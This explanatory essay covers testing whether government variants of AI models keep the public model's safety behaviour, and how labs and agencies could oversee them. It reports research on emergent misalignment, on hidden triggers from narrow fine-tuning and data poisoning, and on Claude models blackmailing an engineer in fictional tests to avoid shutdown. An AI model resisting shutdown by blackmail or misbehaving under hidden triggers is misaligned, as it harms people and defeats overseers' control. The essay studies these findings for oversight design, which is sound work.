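Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave worse in many other situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. On subjects unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

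Training data other than code can cause the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it with 6,000 coding requests, then with wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and personal finance. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Subtle errors would also be harder for a company to spot when checking its training data.

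Later work found high rates of misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time on prompts outside those subjects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers tried to repair the model with two methods that pushed its internal activity towards honesty. These raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, but the model still gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time, which a lab that checked only honesty would have missed.

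Not every model reacts this way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, where the rate of deception rose by 23.1 percentage points and misalignment on a broader benchmark rose by 13.4. But it also cites a finding of no effect in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model. The models that were best aligned at the start deteriorated most, which is a bad sign for a company that starts with a carefully trained commercial model.

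Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage also varied across questions within a single model, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. A lab could perhaps use this to choose test questions for a government variant, but an outsider without access to the model's internals could not.

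*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately across eight open models and 13 training datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour sometimes misbehaved in very different ways. A public model and a government variant could therefore have the same overall rate even if one had become more deceptive and the other more likely to give dangerous advice.

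These experiments used deliberately bad examples, whereas a government variant presumably learns from competent answers to lawful requests. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so there is no reason to expect rates of 30% or 40% from ordinary training on intelligence reports.

### Misbehaviour that needs the right prompt

Another of Betley and colleagues' experiments is closer to the case of a government variant. They used the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. A government variant may likewise learn to do something normally off limits because the customer has a lawful purpose. The trained models showed no apparent problems in the original tests.

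Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, but wrapped each question in text that resembled the training requests, mentioning a class and "legitimate purposes". The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this wrapper and almost never without it. When asked for its thoughts on gender roles, for example, it replied that women belong in the kitchen. For GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code, the rate stayed near zero with or without the wrapper. The older GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the wrapper, so a lab can't assume that a result for one of its models holds for the next.

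Mixing good data into training can hide misalignment without removing it. When a fifth of GPT-4o's new training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt that required answers formatted as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%, even though the questions were still about everyday matters and only the format resembled the insecure code.

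The subject of a question can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. It gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on good examples greatly reduces misaligned answers. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, though this was still about ten times its rate without the prompt.

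Developers also use inoculation prompting. During training, they instruct the model to show a bad behaviour, or tell it the behaviour is acceptable, so that it is less likely to behave that way without the instruction. Anthropic has used this to train its production models. It works on standard tests, but the instruction can become a trigger for bad behaviour. GPT-4.1 models trained under such an instruction to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions went on to give misaligned answers on other subjects when the instruction was used again. The rate was 11.6% for a model trained on its own answers and 21.6% for one trained on another model's.

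Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, while instructing it to adopt an unexpected character. Some of the resulting models gave their name as Hitler even when a system prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character.

Extra training and new instructions can therefore interact. A lab might find that its government variant behaves well under the public system prompt, and that its public model behaves well under the government prompt. The government variant could still misbehave under the government prompt, so the lab has to test the exact combination its customer uses.

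### Does safety training carry over?

A lab that serves both sides needs good behaviour to carry over from the situations where it trained the model to those the lab can't see, and it also needs to avoid emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which models didn't behave the same way on both sides. Almost all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models was ordinary chat. In fictional tests where the models worked as agents, reading emails and using software tools, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one published example, the model's assigned goal was to serve American interests, and it reasoned that blackmail was justified because a decommissioned model couldn't serve them.

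The researchers first generated about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the tests, with the assistant behaving properly in each, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving properly, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much of this data, to about 1%.

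They then trained the model on examples less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant only talks in these examples, but they worked as well as the largest set of imitation tests, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone there. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with broader methods. If the company tuned a government variant until it passed the public model's tests, the variant could likewise misbehave in situations unlike those tests.

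In one set of experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution training survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers. This is encouraging because a government variant also receives training after the public model's safety training. But the later training in the experiments was meant to make the model harmless, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the benefit would survive training meant to make the model refuse less.

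Changing a model's name can also affect its behavior. In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name. Kutasov and colleagues think a new name partly detaches the model from the character that safety training gave it. A contractor that built Claude into a military product under a different name might unintentionally weaken its safeguards.

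On 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, gave a gloomier summary. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, because Kutasov and colleagues picked out the methods that carried over best, and their account of Sonnet 4.5 shows that others didn't carry over as well. They also concede that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested.

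Lindsey also points out that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a tester who compares the written reasoning of two versions may miss the cause of a difference. Anthropic can look at its models' internal activity instead, but outsiders usually can't.

None of this research tested a classified deployment. The work on emergent misalignment used small, artificial datasets, and Kutasov and colleagues used versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku in fictional scenarios. The results still show that a company has to test both versions of a model, because it can't infer a government variant's behaviour from the public model's scores. Extra training can affect more of a model's behaviour than intended, and safety training may not carry over to new settings.

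### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a lab's public model complies with 1% of forbidden requests, and the lab wants to know whether its government variant complies with 2%. It sends the same number of prompts to each version and counts the answers that should have been refusals. The number of prompts per version, n, is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

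Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm, and is 1.96 if the lab accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none. The value of z₂ sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%. So

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] ÷ 0.01² = 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The lab would expect about 23 bad answers from the public model and 46 from the variant. Rarer behaviour takes many more prompts:

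| Rise in compliance | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | About 200 |
| 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |

An AI company can easily send 2,300 prompts, but each one has to be different. Asking 23 questions 100 times each would reveal much less, because a model tends to respond to the same question in the same way. In the experiment with 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o's remaining misbehaviour was concentrated in two of the eight questions, so a tester who left those two out would have found almost no misbehaviour.

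The lab needs fewer prompts if it sends the same ones to both versions and compares the answers in pairs. In the best case, where the variant answers every forbidden request that the public model answers and some others, about 800 prompts would be enough.

Grading errors push the required number of prompts back up. The lab would probably use another AI model as the judge, and Domingues and colleagues warn that measured rates of misalignment depend on the judge, the questions and the threshold for calling an answer bad. If the judge wrongly counted 1% of refusals as compliance, the lab would need about 3,900 prompts per version instead of 2,300.

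Finding no significant difference also wouldn't prove that the two versions behave alike. With 2,300 prompts per version, the lab would miss a doubling from 1% to 2% one time in five. Even if it measured exactly 1% in both versions, the true rates could still plausibly differ by as much as 0.6 percentage points in either direction. A company that claims its versions behave the same should therefore report how large a difference its test could rule out.

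### What a test without classified material would miss

Even a large test can miss a difference in behavior if it leaves out the situations where the difference appears. Suppose a government variant and the public model both comply with 1% of forbidden requests in ordinary text. When the requests come with classified documents, the variant complies with 10% and the public model still complies with 1%. A test without classified documents would find no difference between them.

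If 5% of the prompts contained classified material, the variant's overall rate would be 1.45%, and the lab would need about 9,400 prompts per version to detect the rise. If every prompt did, about 100 per version would be enough.

The test also has to separate the change that the customer asked for from the change that would break a safety commitment:

| | Ordinary material | Classified material |
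|---|---|---|
| Permitted request | Both versions should help | The government variant should refuse less |
| Forbidden request | Both versions should refuse | Both versions should still refuse |

Here a forbidden request means one that the company's terms rule out for the government customer as well. A single refusal rate for all classified material would mix forbidden requests with permitted ones. If the variant refused less often, the lab couldn't tell whether the variant had become more useful to analysts or more dangerous.

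Staff without clearances can't write prompts that contain real secrets, but they could write imitations with false markings and invented operations. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that testing with these would reveal some problems, since a simple formatting instruction brought out misbehaviour in models trained on insecure code. But those researchers knew what was in the training data, and someone who didn't know about the poisoned fish recipes would have had no reason to ask about a fishing trip. A variant trained on intelligence reports might react to a code name or a style of reporting that only cleared readers would recognise.

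Cleared staff could write better prompts and compare how the government variant and the public model respond to them. They couldn't send secret prompts to a commercial service, so the lab would have to install a copy of its public model on the classified network.

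## What arrangements could keep one standard across the division?

A lab needs the government's permission to run almost any check on a classified network, including installing its public model there. The US government has long placed monitors inside private companies that do classified work, but it does this to protect itself from the companies' foreign owners.

### How the Pentagon keeps foreign owners at a distance

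In 1992, Thomson-CSF, which the French government mostly owned, agreed to pay $450 million for the missile division of LTV, a bankrupt American manufacturer. The division worked with military secrets, so the Pentagon's security agency wanted to limit Thomson's control. Thomson expected to choose a few of the division's directors, but the agency wanted it to choose none, and Thomson withdrew. The next best offer for the division was $385 million.

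Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, recounts this case and counts about 400 contractors with some arrangement of this kind, including the US operations of Rolls-Royce, BAE and Siemens. When a foreign owner controls a contractor, the security agency, now called the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), mainly uses two types of contract. Thomson was hoping for a special security agreement. Going by DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* and Verstein's account, it works like this:

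1. The company appoints three outside directors, who are US citizens with clearances and have no earlier ties to it. The owner proposes them and DCSA has to approve them.
2. The owner also gets one or two "inside directors". They have a say in the business but no clearance, and may not see classified information or influence classified contracts.
3. The outside directors and one or two cleared officers form a government security committee, which oversees the classified work.
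4. The committee controls contact with the owner. It decides how much notice the owner must give before a visit, and the company follows a written plan for emails, calls and video meetings.
5. Every year, the company files a compliance report, the committee and the outside directors sign certifications, and DCSA carries out a review. The agreement expires after five years.

The agency wanted Thomson to accept a proxy agreement, which is stricter. Under this arrangement, three cleared Americans exercise almost all the owner's rights, and the owner has no directors. The owner has a say only in a few major decisions, such as a merger or a bankruptcy filing. In return, the company can work with the most sensitive categories of secrets without the extra government approval that a special security agreement may require.

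Under both agreements, the owner needs the agency's consent to replace one of the approved outsiders. A former senior official told Verstein that they knew of no outside director who lost the job during the official's five years there.

### Do these agreements protect secrets?

Verstein's answer is "far from certain". Inspectors rated 19% of companies with these agreements "commendable" in 2014, compared with 17% of all defence contractors in 2012. But a 2011 report found that 1.7% of foreign-influenced companies had one of the two lowest ratings, compared with 0.7% of other contractors. Each comparison is weak evidence about the outside directors, because the agency also watches foreign-owned companies more closely.

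The individual failures are more informative. Government auditors found one proxy holder whose consulting company did a lot of business with the foreign owner. Another became the contractor's chief executive, at almost six times the pay, and remained a proxy holder even after the agency found out. According to Verstein, BAE withheld security reports on its F-35 fighter work for two years by wrongly claiming they were privileged.

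Outside directors also have a conflict of interest that no rule about secrets removes. Some sit on ten or more of these boards, and a director with a reputation for being difficult may not get the next appointment. In an August 2025 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Warren asked the GAO to study this problem, along with directors' pay and qualifications.

The agency can't make up for weak directors with frequent inspections. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) found that oversight of foreign-influenced contractors depended on the contractors reporting their own foreign business. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reported that DCSA had 479 staff to oversee more than 12,500 cleared facilities, most of them American-owned. In fiscal year 2025, they recorded 815 security violations and carried out about 4,600 reviews, which works out to one review per facility every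 2.7 years on average. Pentagon guidance generally calls for one every 12 or 18 months. The workload may also grow. A rule the Pentagon proposed in May would extend the foreign-ownership requirements to many contractors doing unclassified work, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026).

The agreements are expensive too. One director told Verstein that a $2 billion company had spent $30 million to keep a single unclassified contract from undermining its classified ones.

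### A cleared safety committee

An AI lab couldn't copy one of these agreements unchanged, because they protect the government from the parent company, whereas a safety commitment requires the parent company's rules to bind the government unit. If a foreign parent had publicly promised to keep its technology out of autonomous weapons, its inside directors couldn't enforce that promise on a classified contract, because they aren't allowed to influence the work. The same agreement at an AI lab would make the government unit more independent of the lab's safety rules.

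The government security committee is still a useful model. A lab's board could appoint a committee of three outsiders and a head of safety, all with security clearances, to check whether the government unit keeps the company's public commitments. The committee would have the power to suspend a deployment. All its members could see the evidence, so none would have to persuade uncleared colleagues to give up a contract for reasons those colleagues weren't allowed to hear.

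The hard part is deciding who appoints and dismisses the outsiders. In a foreign-owned company, requiring the government's approval protects them from the owner. In an AI lab, the same rule would give the Pentagon, as the customer, a say over its own inspectors. The Justice Department faced a similar problem with corporate monitors, the outsiders who oversee a company after it has broken the law. Prosecutors had been giving these jobs to friends and former colleagues, and Congress held hearings. The department then barred prosecutors from choosing a monitor alone and told them to offer the company three candidates where practical. For an AI lab, a body independent of both the company and the Pentagon could propose the candidates, and its consent could be required to dismiss an outsider.

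The Pentagon would still control clearances and access. So the contract would have to give the committee the right to see logs and incident reports, and let the lab suspend service if the Pentagon withdrew that access.

The Pentagon would probably resist the power to suspend most, especially since an appeals court treated a supplier's enforceable restrictions as a security risk. It might accept a narrower power that let the committee refuse new uses and new versions of the model immediately, but required 30 days' notice before ending an existing service. No commander would then lose the model in the middle of an operation, but misuse could continue during the notice period. If ten requests a day crossed a red line, the customer could make another 300 before the service ended.

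The committee would be cheap, since most outside directors at foreign-owned contractors earn five-figure fees. The lab would risk far more by giving the committee the power to end a large contract.

### Comparing the two models

A committee that reads logs can find misuse, but it may not notice that the government's model has become more likely to help with forbidden requests. To detect this, cleared evaluators would have to give the same prompts to the public and government models on the classified network. They would repeat the test whenever the company changed the government model, its instructions or its filters.

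Most of the effort goes into writing the prompts. A useful comparison may need about 2,300, which would take a cleared analyst nearly ten weeks of full-time work at ten minutes each. The evaluators could reuse the set on later versions of the model, as long as they kept it from the developers, who might otherwise train the model to pass.

The Pentagon already tests new versions of Claude before using them, so evaluators could add the comparison to that step. The company could then publish a result such as "On requests our terms forbid, the government model complied at most one percentage point more often than the public model." Publishing this would reveal nothing about a military operation. It also wouldn't show how the military uses the model's answers, so it could supplement the committee's work but not replace it.

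### Publishing the exceptions

Readers of a usage policy can't tell how much a company has relaxed it for the government. A law firm that screens a new lawyer from a matter involving a former client has to notify that client in writing, and an AI company could similarly notify the public of each exception. It would state which rule it had relaxed and for what type of customer, which limits remained, whether the safety framework still applied, and when the exception would expire.

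Such a notice needn't name an agency or an operation. Anthropic has already announced that selected agencies may use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, so at least some exceptions can be public. If the existence of an exception were secret, the company could still count it in a published total, so readers would know the list was incomplete.

The main drawbacks are commercial and political. Other customers might ask for the same terms, and employees might object to them, as Google's staff did. A company would also be tempted to leave out the most embarrassing exceptions. The cleared committee could certify every year that the list and the total were complete, as outside directors certify compliance now. A false certificate would at least give a regulator a specific public statement to challenge, much as the SEC challenged what the broker Virtu told its customers about its barrier.

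### Reporting to Congress

The committee could explain the secret exceptions, and any breaches, to the congressional committees that oversee the military and the intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies already brief these committees on secret programmes. Their members don't work for the company or the Pentagon, and they can hold hearings, cut funding or change the law.

But lawmakers can't always get an answer. In August, Congress began asking why the government's AI testing centre had stopped publishing its reports, and the centre still wasn't publishing in November. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by early August lawmakers had also criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Legislators also have no duty to uphold a company's promises, and some might hear about a red line and urge the company to drop it. Reporting to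 Congress would therefore be most useful if the contract or the law already made the commitment binding.

### Who would enforce it?

All these arrangements need an enforcer outside the company, because a board that can create a safety committee can also abolish it. The Pentagon has the necessary access, but it is also the customer. The obvious alternative is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

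The centre is poorly placed to do the job. An Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), reported on 8 November that it had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

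An earlier report supports the former officials' account. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's story that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, some months before Congress asked about the missing reports. The timing fits the critics' fears but doesn't show that the White House stopped the centre from publishing.

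Closer ties to the White House would be a problem for this job even if nobody interfered with the centre's results, because the centre and the military customer it would be checking both answer to the president. The centre also has little money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's and about 6% of what DCSA spent on industrial security in 2025.

The administration has other plans for checking models but has said little about them. In September, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News noted that officials hadn't said how they would monitor the pact.

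Executive Order 14409, issued in June, set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model passes a secret threshold, the government asks the developer for access up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to selected "trusted partners". By mid-October, the administration hadn't released its framework for this. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, noted that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The order is about what a model can do before release, so a company could comply fully without anyone comparing its public and government models.

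### Outside examiners

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities, staff with security clearances and Pentagon contracts. They take no money from AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use.

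This is a sensible way to measure a model's abilities, since the Pentagon has good reason to want an accurate answer. It is less suitable for checking whether the Pentagon has kept to a company's red lines. The examiners would be independent of the company but would depend on the Pentagon for funding, which is another case of impaired objectivity.

The GAO might be a better choice for that task. It works for Congress and has experience auditing classified programmes. But its latest audit of DCSA took 18 months, and an AI company may release several new models in that time. It would be more practical for the research centres to run the paired tests and for the GAO to check every year or two that they had done so honestly. Congress would have to ask the GAO to do this, and the Pentagon would have to open its logs.

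### Secrecy, speed and democracy

Secrecy is a good reason to withhold prompts, logs and the names of programmes, but a weaker reason to withhold the existence of a rule. In the foreign-ownership programme, officials treated the two alike. The government refused to give Verstein a list of the companies or their directors, on the theory that spies and terrorists could use it. As a result, after decades of these agreements, outsiders still can't tell whether they are worth the money.

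Checks also take time. If a lab replaced its government model every three months and each review took three weeks, users would spend almost a quarter of each cycle waiting for the better model. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that an outside assessor would add time and expense, but considers both manageable because the research centres already have the staff and facilities. Evaluators could test a new version while the old one stayed in use, so a review would delay the improvement without interrupting anyone's work. In an emergency, the Pentagon could use the new model first and let evaluators test it afterwards, provided the company published how often this happened.

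The most fundamental objection is that a company shouldn't police its own government. Voters didn't choose the safety committee, and its members might block a lawful operation over a promise that Congress never approved. This is a serious argument against a broad power to suspend deployments, and a good reason to limit that power to new uses and require notice before ending a service.

The argument that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI is much weaker against paired tests and published exceptions, which don't stop the government from doing anything. If they are to decide, legislators and voters need to know which limits the military has asked companies to remove. A company that publishes its exceptions gives them some of that information and leaves the decision to them.
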